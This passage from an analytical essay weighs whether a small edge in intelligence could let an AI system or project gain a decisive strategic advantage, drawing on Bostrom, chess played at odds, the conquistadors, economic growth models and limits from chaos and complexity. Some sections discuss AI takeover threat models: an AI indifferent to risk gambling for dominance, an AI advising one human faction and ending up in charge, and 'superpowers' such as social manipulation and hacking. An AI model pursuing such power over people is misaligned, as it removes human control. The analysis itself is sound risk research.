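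The objection depends on developers finding the simple changes quickly. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks such changes probably did exist for chimpanzees, and that the question is whether we should expect people to miss the equivalent ones in AI. People do sometimes miss them for a while. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%, without retraining. But other developers were using the trick within months, and it improved some kinds of problem much more than others. Unlike evolution, people look for improvements deliberately, but they don't find all of them at once.

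Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, used human evolution to argue for a more abrupt change. In his 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", he predicted that an AI system's abilities would at some point begin to generalise well across many fields at once. Human ancestors evolved to deal with problems like finding food and getting on with their neighbours, and the abilities they acquired later turned out to work for physics and engineering as well. (Soares was mainly worried that the system's good behaviour would fail to generalise in the same way, which is a question about its goals.)

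Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. A brain learns throughout its life, far faster than natural selection changes genes, but genes don't pass on what it learned. A hunter might spend forty years learning where animals go in each season, and before culture existed, nearly all of that knowledge was lost when he died. Once people could pass on even part of what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate across generations. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly without a comparable change in the brain.

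In AI training, each step adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. Learning isn't lost between steps the way much of it is when an animal dies, so AI can't make the sudden gain that humans made when culture began to preserve what each generation learned. Pope argued that the human jump is therefore not evidence for a fast takeoff in AI, though he still thought one was possible by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

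This seems right about training, but less clearly right about what happens afterwards. Because language models are weak at continual learning, they usually lose what they work out during a task. Suppose two copies of a programming agent track down the same obscure bug at the same time for two different companies. Neither benefits from the other's work, and a third copy may have to start again the next day. AI systems therefore have something like the hunter's problem, and since developers run so many copies, much of what they learn may be lost.

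If developers found a reliable way to combine what all the copies learn, the gain could be large. They are already working on this, so it probably would not surprise them the way culture might have surprised an observer of early humans. The improvement could also come gradually, because saved notes and regular retraining already recover some of the lost knowledge. However, nobody knows how much useful learning the copies lose, or whether many copies would mostly learn the same things.

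### A small difference that opens a cumulative process

Human evolution suggests that a small mental difference can matter enormously when it allows knowledge to accumulate. Premise 1 is too strong if it means that somewhat more intelligence automatically brings much more power. Neanderthals died out despite their large brains, and modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their history.

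Henrich's model shows how this could work. In an isolated group of 3,000 people, a skill slowly decays if α, the typical loss in copying it, is nine times β, a measure of how much learners' results vary. If a second group of the same size had slightly better learners, who reduced the loss by 11% to eight times β, it would need only about 1,700 people to sustain the skill, so its skill would improve every generation. The two groups would still look alike after a few generations, but the difference would be clear after a few hundred.

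This version gives more weight to learning from others than Bostrom does, but is compatible with his view that the advantage compounded over generations. It also explains why chimpanzees are less than a third as powerful as we are. They pass on some behaviours, such as local ways of using tools, but each generation adds little that the next one keeps.

We can't tell from one species how often a small difference has this effect. The case isn't a random sample either, because, as Yudkowsky notes, planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. Elephants and whales have had very large brains for millions of years without starting such a process. A somewhat better machine might therefore be like the first humans who could build on what they learned, or like an ape with a somewhat better memory.

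Unlike early humans, machines can also start from existing human culture. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models don't have to reinvent farming or algebra. They can start near the point humans have reached and may go further. But humans accumulate knowledge too, which chimpanzees could barely do when humans became their rivals. A machine would face eight billion people with libraries, laboratories and other machines.

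People could also learn from what the machines discover. A chimpanzee can't read a chemistry textbook, but a chemist can read a machine's proof or repeat its experiment, and other companies can copy a method once they know it works. That would keep people closer to the machines than chimpanzees are to us, but people would lose much of this protection if a laboratory kept its results secret or the results came to depend on ideas that no person could follow.

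Some of human culture isn't in the training data. Nurses, machinists and cooks know many things that nobody has written down, and they usually learned them by watching someone and practising. A machine could lack this kind of knowledge, as Burke and Wills did at Cooper Creek, even if it had read every published book. Robots and cameras might let machines learn it directly. Until then, they would have to get it from people or rediscover it by trial and error in the physical world.

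## When a small edge in problem-solving is decisive

Premise 3 is that an edge in intelligence can decide who controls events. In human evolution, a small mental difference had enormous results. A small edge could also decide a contest between rivals who both already have science and industry, by recurring, by compounding, or by taking one side past a threshold first.

### Repetition, compounding and thresholds

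A side with a 55% chance of winning each contest wins a best-of-11 match 63% of the time, a best-of-101 match 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time. Casinos make money from roulette in the same way, with a small advantage on each of many spins.

This assumes that the contests are independent. Suppose instead that the weather is the same for the whole match and is equally likely to be good or bad. The side with the edge has a 65% chance of winning each contest in good weather and a 45% chance in bad weather. Its average chance is still 55%, but it now wins a best-of-101 match only 58% of the time, because bad weather lowers its chances in every contest. Similarly, a brilliant strategist's plans can all fail together if they depend on the same mistaken belief.

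The better side also has to survive its early losses. Suppose two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has everything, and the better player starts with 10 coins against 1,000. If each bet were even, she would win everything about 1% of the time, but with a 55% chance on each bet she does so 87% of the time. So a small edge can overcome a hundredfold disadvantage in resources. But if her opponent can insist on bets of ten coins, losing the first one ruins her, and her chance of winning everything falls to 18%.

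A small edge compounds into a large lead only if the difference in growth rates lasts. An economy that grows by 4% a year becomes 50 times as large in a century, while one that grows by 2% becomes about seven times as large. If they started equal, the faster one ends up about seven times as large as the slower one. If the slower one matches its rival's growth rate after 20 years, the lead stays at 47%. Catching up from far behind is also slow unless the difference in growth rates is large. At 4% a year against 2%, an economy that began at 1% of its rival's size would need 237 years to draw level. If it grew by 100% a year and its rival by 10%, it would need less than eight years.

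A threshold is a capability that the other side can't counter. Suppose one laboratory needs ten years to develop a weapon and its rival needs ten and a half. If the weapon can disarm the rival within three months, that 5% difference in time is decisive. If the leader needs two more years to build enough of the weapons, the rival will have developed the weapon too by then. The lead also isn't decisive if the rival can copy the weapon sooner or find a defence against it.

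### Decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of his book, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to determine the future. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for complete world domination. A project with this advantage might never use it. If it did, it might form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency powerful enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

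Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for her reading group on Bostrom's book, that his historical examples suggest leading projects are typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff is shorter than that lead, the leading project completes it before any other project begins its own.

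A head start shorter than the takeoff can also be decisive if progress accelerates. Suppose a system's ability after t months is 1/(1 − t/12), where 1 is the human level, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. When the rival starts, the leader is only a third ahead. At 11.9 months, the leader has reached 120 and the rival 3.9, so the same three-month lead now makes the leader about 30 times as capable.

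Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. People tend to avoid enormous gambles, and their subordinates may refuse to cooperate. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of global dominance and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI indifferent to risk might accept it.

The early nuclear age is the usual example of a threshold. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that a country with nuclear weapons automatically beats one without them, provided it is willing to use them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. One of Grace's commenters thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and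 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The threshold may therefore have been a large arsenal rather than the first bomb, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb before the American arsenal was very large.

In Chapter 6, Bostrom describes the "cognitive superpowers" that he thinks would matter most. *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the reading group, summarises them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and a system's ability to improve its own intelligence. A system need not start with them all, since one that was very good at AI research might give itself social skills.

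The superpowers would work in different ways. A hacker can try thousands of networks, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences, so a small edge can add up over many attempts. Profits from a business can compound. Technology research might produce a weapon that nobody else can counter.

Grace notes that a very capable AI need not have any strategic advantage. Its copies could together outperform all of humanity and still work for thousands of customers, many of them competing with each other.

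In a guest contribution to the same post, Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader answered that the team would need only enough power to defeat the world's armies, or could steal what it lacked. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the reverse.

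### Chess with missing pieces

Christiano's calculation treats power as roughly proportional to resources. Chess lets us measure how far skill can make up for having fewer resources, because a strong player can start with some pieces missing, which is called playing at odds. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its free neural-network chess program for such games.

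Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% in games between them, and a player rated 35 points above should score about 55%. An average club player might be rated 1500, and a world champion is rated around 2800.

| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
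| No rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| No queen, against an opponent with one knight missing | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | International master Felix Xie | Won 32–25 |
| No queen, against an opponent with one knight missing | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

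The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. He estimates that at the slower speed, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if given an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight. In very fast games, he thinks a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even with an extra queen.

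The other two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat the program over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the slower of the two speeds allowed. Only Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day.

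Chess programs have quickly become better at playing at knight odds, where they start without one of their knights. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result at these odds, in official matches at one time control, was by the program Komodo Dragon, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten against grandmasters.

Leela usually wins by keeping the position complicated and recovering its disadvantage a little at a time. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. This is partly because the risk of a mistake accumulates over a long game. If a person has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake on each move, the chance of making at least one in 70 moves is 76%. Players with an extra queen but one fewer knight needed more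 than 70 moves on average to beat Leela.

When Leela gave human opponents rook odds, it performed about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. If the same is true outside chess, an AI's edge would matter more in a crisis that lasted hours than in one that lasted years.

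The exact figures are uncertain. Most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which compiles online games with many different handicaps, also describes its statistics as biased in Leela's favour. But the results are too lopsided for these problems to explain. An edge in skill can be worth a rook or more, even against people who have studied the game for decades.

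The result may not carry over to politics or war. Chess and Go have exact rules, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself many times. Nobody can practise taking over a country that way. A general can also win by doing something the opposing strategist did not know was possible.

The people in these games also had to play without computer help, since Kaufman would not pay anyone he suspected of using it. A master with an extra rook and an ordinary chess program on a phone would almost certainly beat Leela. So a person with an AI slightly worse than the leader's may need a much smaller material advantage than a person with no AI.

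Chess could also understate what a clever player can do. In the real world, someone who starts with few resources can sometimes acquire more, but Leela can't recruit its opponent's pieces or bring in extra ones from another game.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small edge can be decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell to his forces two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean within a few years.

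In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo rejects the simple model in which a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquistadors had better technology, but not by enough to explain their success on its own. He also credits their experience in war and diplomacy. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés's plan of seizing the emperor.

Historians give much more of the credit to allies. The great majority of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan were native, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Cortés lost hundreds of men when he fled the city in 1520 and survived because the Tlaxcalans gave him refuge. Like the player with ten coins, he needed a reserve to survive a bad start, and his allies provided it.

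In *The Aztec Empire*, a student essay on why the empire's subjects defected, Gardiner warns that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and describe the native population as childlike. Stories about cunning Spaniards outwitting naive locals therefore come partly from people with an interest in justifying the conquest.

In a comment on Grace's post, Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a war between groups of people, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a war between people and robots. But Cortés could recruit the Tlaxcalans because they already wanted to defeat the Aztecs, so his success doesn't show that a clever outsider could divide a united society.

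Disease is the other main explanation. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo has argued that even if disease made these empires ten times weaker, the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered. But an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, which could make it far more than ten times weaker.

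Afonso had no such help from disease, and his enemies had guns and steel, so his case is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument. But he took ports, where Portuguese ships and cannon were most useful, and did not conquer India. He also failed to take Aden in 1513.

Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick unusual successes, because all three men came from the same small region within a few decades. But others from that region failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Narváez's force had much the same weapons and knowledge of war as Cortés's.

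The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so the conquests are evidence about technology, experience and luck. The conquests support premise 3 only if greater intelligence could give a machine similar advantages. But they show that a small force can sometimes win with far less than half of the world's power, which weakens Christiano's objection.

### Whether rivals would keep up

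The conquistadors' enemies had little time to copy their weapons, whereas AI companies watch each other constantly. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected innovations to leak and AI projects to trade them. A project that shared parts and ideas could then outgrow one that kept everything secret. He also doubted that a single great insight would put anyone far ahead. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

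In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that since the eighteenth century, the most powerful country had several times been strong enough to defeat the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years might therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, or about four months if it were 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30% or more that some project in such a world would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

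In his model, every project can use all public discoveries, and each can also keep its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secret discoveries has the most ideas to work with, so it can pull further ahead even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries. He acknowledged that secrets leak, as happened when Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. But he thought a single AI company would be much easier to secure than a national economy, and noted that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

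He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead and everyone's research then becomes ten times faster. Its rivals now need less than four months to reach the point where the project is today. The lead needed for world domination might also shrink tenfold, from 30 years to three, in which case the project would be no closer to having the lead it needs.

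Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind pushes both cars, as public discoveries help both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks. The leader keeps its lead only if most of the acceleration comes from its own secret work. He still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the research that mattered.

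The lags measured by 2026 were short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months. In one of the best-known cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a similar reasoning model.

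These figures support Hanson, but they probably understate the leaders' advantage. They compare public models, and companies often have better ones they have not released. They also don't measure how many copies each side can run. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies.

The effect of a seven-month lag also depends on who speeds up. If the leader and its rivals all become ten times faster, the rivals reach the leader's old position in about three weeks. If only the leader speeds up, it makes as much progress in seven months as it would have made in nearly six years at the old rate. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AIs do all the research, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking. This would protect the leader only if its AIs were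 loyal and its computers were hard to hack.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes its own conclusions as tentative, considers what would happen if AI made economic growth faster and faster. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time and k sets the speed. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so a larger one grows faster.

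Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. When the larger one reaches 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and when the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 98%, although both follow the same equation. The equation eventually gives an infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Forethought also says that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

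Because other countries can trade with one another, a leading economy should be compared with all of them combined. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading with everyone else, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought thinks AI might take the United States past half on its own, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.

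The US government has made a similar comparison. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when Europe's economies pulled far ahead of China's, and ends with the president's plans to keep America in front.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover how to build those machines if it stopped trading. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its economy could double every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also reduce trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

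Forethought considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can grow quickly by copying what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to build, and when a company sells access to a model, rivals can train on the model's answers. Physical products are also hard to protect from copying, since a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

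AI may be especially hard to keep within the country that develops it, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American AI could earn more by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories than by leaving those factories idle. Many of the first robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany. American companies might still own them or take most of the profit, but Germany would have the machines and the people who had worked with them.

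Forethought therefore thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies would have to trust each other, because if 51 people out of 100 can combine to leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might prevent this, and a single country could stop its own regions from breaking away.

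A country might also claim energy and materials in space, where nearly all of the Sun's light goes. Forethought thinks this could help a dominant country stay dominant. Claiming these resources would create dominance only if a small lead let one country take nearly everything, for instance if a country with 60% of world output could secure more than 90% of the solar system.

### Coalitions and sabotage

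Rivals who can't catch up might still be able to stop the leader. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that great powers already have good reason to sabotage any project that might give a rival control of the world. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If it works, the leader risks being sabotaged before its lead becomes decisive.

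It works only if rivals notice the project in time, can damage it badly enough, and are willing to risk a war. They would probably notice a huge data centre, but not necessarily a software improvement inside one. A very fast takeoff might also leave them too little time to agree on what they had seen. According to the commentary, a sufficiently strong AI could presumably undermine nuclear deterrence itself, so the leader might no longer fear retaliation.

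Weaker powers could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that this would be easy, because AI progress depends heavily on small numbers of talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could gain a decisive advantage. The Tlaxcalans, for example, helped the Spanish defeat the most powerful state in their region and then came under Spanish rule.

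People close to the AI companies disagree about how likely any of this is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI could give democracies "robust military superiority", which may fall well short of world domination.

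Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that fear of this could lead its rivals to strike first. But they think the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that AI could make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a paper from the research organisation RAND that treats the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage as one of five main uncertainties in American AI strategy. RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open.

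Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that world domination is too high a standard for judging the danger from AI. He proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI cause a catastrophe for human society, and thought an AI could gain one without a fast takeoff. Many AIs might also acquire power gradually as people handed over more decisions to them. Rivals with equally good technology could deter a conqueror, but might not be able to protect themselves from someone who only wanted to release an engineered virus.

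## Limits on what greater intelligence can achieve

The benefit of greater intelligence depends on the task. A brilliant negotiator might double the price a company sells for, but even a genius can't expect to call more than half of a long series of fair coin tosses correctly. If most tasks that lead to power are like predicting coin tosses, an edge in intelligence won't decide who controls events.

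Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrowed a question from economics to think about this. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot, so economists would say that its marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei proposed asking about marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more a task yields when the mind working on it becomes somewhat more intelligent. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubted that they would transform the world within days, and also that they would make little difference. He listed five things that could hold them back:

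- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
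- Physical laws set limits on how fast signals travel and how little energy a computation needs.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks ten times faster finishes in 6.4 years. One that thinks a thousand times faster needs just over six, so the last hundredfold increase in speed saves less than five months. A mind that thought better might save much more time by choosing experiments so well that it needed only a third of them.

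### Ceilings and bottlenecks

Some of these limits are permanent, while others last only until somebody finds a way around them. Amodei expects external limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time. For example, more intelligence can't replace missing data from a particle accelerator, but it could help people build a bigger one.

| Limit | What a cleverer mind could do | What would remain |
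|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Choose better experiments, run more at once, test cells instead of animals | Some waiting |
| Missing data | Learn more from existing data, build better instruments | Facts that nobody can observe |
| Complexity | Predict averages, or keep the system under control | Distant details of chaotic systems |
| Human constraints | Persuade people, improve the rules | People who keep refusing |
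| Physical law | Get closer to the limit | The limit itself |

Human constraints also depend on whether the AI respects them. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law and avoid harming anyone. An AI trying to take control, the case that worries people most, might ignore the rules for clinical trials, so these constraints would offer the least protection against it.

In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Amodei largely agrees that they could be in the long run, so the dispute is mainly about how long that would take, and therefore how much time rivals would have to respond.

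Amodei's strongest argument for high returns to intelligence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He notes that a small number of researchers make such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. He thinks the rate of these discoveries could rise at least tenfold if there were many more talented researchers.

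This is reasonable evidence that people are missing opportunities in biology. But a good idea is much easier to recognise after it has worked. Someone in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out of thousands of other curiosities. The researchers who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories and funding.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles in every period of length D, a forecast stays useful for a time

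T = D × log₂(E / e)

where e is the error in the first measurement and E is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Suppose the system is a drifting object, its position error doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches a kilometre. If we measure its starting position to within a metre, the forecast lasts about 10 days. If we measure it 1,000 times more precisely, to within a millimetre, it lasts about 20 days. Measuring to within a thousandth of a millimetre, another 1,000 times better, adds only 10 more days.

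More computing power doesn't remove the limit that chaos puts on forecasting, because even a perfect calculation starts from an imperfect measurement, and in a chaotic system small errors grow quickly. A superintelligence with the same instruments as ours could improve on our forecasts only to the extent that our errors come from bad models or rough calculations. That may leave a lot of room for improvement in many systems, but measurement errors alone would ruin its forecasts almost as soon as they would ruin ours.

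A superintelligence might not need detailed predictions, though. We can predict that July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Someone who can act on a system may not need a long forecast either. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so a computer corrects their path many times a second. The computer doesn't have to predict where the plane would drift in an hour, but it does need constant measurements and a connection to the controls. A superintelligence wouldn't automatically have these for a country or an economy.

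### Games that a perfect player loses

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total removed in each round to four. For example, if the first player takes one stone, the second takes three. A superintelligence that has to go first will therefore lose to a child who knows this rule.

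Even the most skilled player can't always win a fair game. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts, on the standard eight-by-eight board, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A superintelligence could therefore do no better than draw against an existing program that plays perfectly.

But an advantage protects people only if they know how to use it, so the child has to know the rule. If the machine always takes one stone until the child makes a mistake, a child who chooses at random wins only one game in 243. For the same reason, Leela could beat strong players after giving up a rook, although a perfect opponent would almost certainly have won.

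Some advantages take little intelligence to use. A bank clerk can hold off a cleverer fraudster on the phone by refusing to send large sums until a second person signs in person at the branch, as long as she follows the rule every time. The fraudster's best chance is to persuade her to make an exception or to find a different bank, and unlike a player in a board game, he is free to try both.

### Why hard problems are often solvable

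Computer scientists measure how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. A salesman who wants the shortest route through 20 cities and back home has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years to check them all, and nearly ten million years for 25 cities. A computer a thousand times faster could check every route for only 22 cities in two years.

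Ramez Naam once argued against a sudden leap to superintelligence by pointing to problems that become much harder as they get larger. If most important problems are like this, a much more capable machine will solve only slightly larger ones than we can.

Gwern replies that solving the travelling salesman problem doesn't require checking every route. Better algorithms have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, an error of that size would be less than five kilometres.

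The theory usually describes the hardest examples of a problem, while people mostly face easier ones. Naam gave protein folding as one example of a problem that can become exponentially difficult. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has since won its creators a Nobel Prize. It could learn from proteins that scientists had already studied, so it didn't have to solve every imaginable case.

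Another option is often to change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern's most worrying example is the US National Security Agency, whose methods Edward Snowden revealed. The agency could often avoid solving the mathematical problem that protects an encrypted message by intercepting a computer in the post and bugging it, stealing the key, or reading the message before it was encrypted.

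People and machines face the same theoretical limits, so those limits can't be used to predict which will do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that robots wouldn't need perfect solutions to defeat humanity, only imperfect methods that worked better than ours.

A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI* still thinks complexity theory is a decent guide to difficulty, provided one asks how hard it is to find an approximate answer in a typical case. Sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. An approximate answer is nearly as good as the best one when looking for the shortest route, but decrypting a message requires the exact key. Gwern's argument shows that computational hardness is a weak reason to expect little from superintelligence in general, but not that any particular problem will become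 easy.

### Where capability could level off

These limits apply even to the best possible mind. AI might stop improving long before it reached that point, and Ord, writing in August 2026, lists six places where this could happen:

| What sets the limit | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose unbalanced games and can't predict everything |
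| Available resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use computing power badly |
| Training data | Some knowledge is hard to collect or to put into words |
| The starting AI | Its own weaknesses may stop it from getting any further |

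Ord warns that people sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the first of these limits, and then describe the resulting AI as if it knew everything or reasoned perfectly. The explosion might stop at a much lower level. Explosions that began with different kinds of AI could also end at different levels.

There is no obvious reason for most of these limits to lie near human ability. The human brain doesn't use silicon chips or AI companies' training methods, so it would be a coincidence if those reached their limits at the human level. Training data is the most likely exception, because AI systems learn so much from what people have written. A system can learn beyond its human examples by trial and error, but it needs feedback on which attempts succeeded. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not produce good performance in fields where no program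 can score the answers.

### Whether people are already near the limit

A superintelligence couldn't greatly exceed people at a task if they were already close to the best possible performance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already this close at many important tasks. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess. They also think the fair comparison is with people who use AI as a tool, since humans have always become more powerful by using technology.

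"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tasks have high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance and that no amount of skill can remove.

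The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, shows what this means. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts f, the average score is

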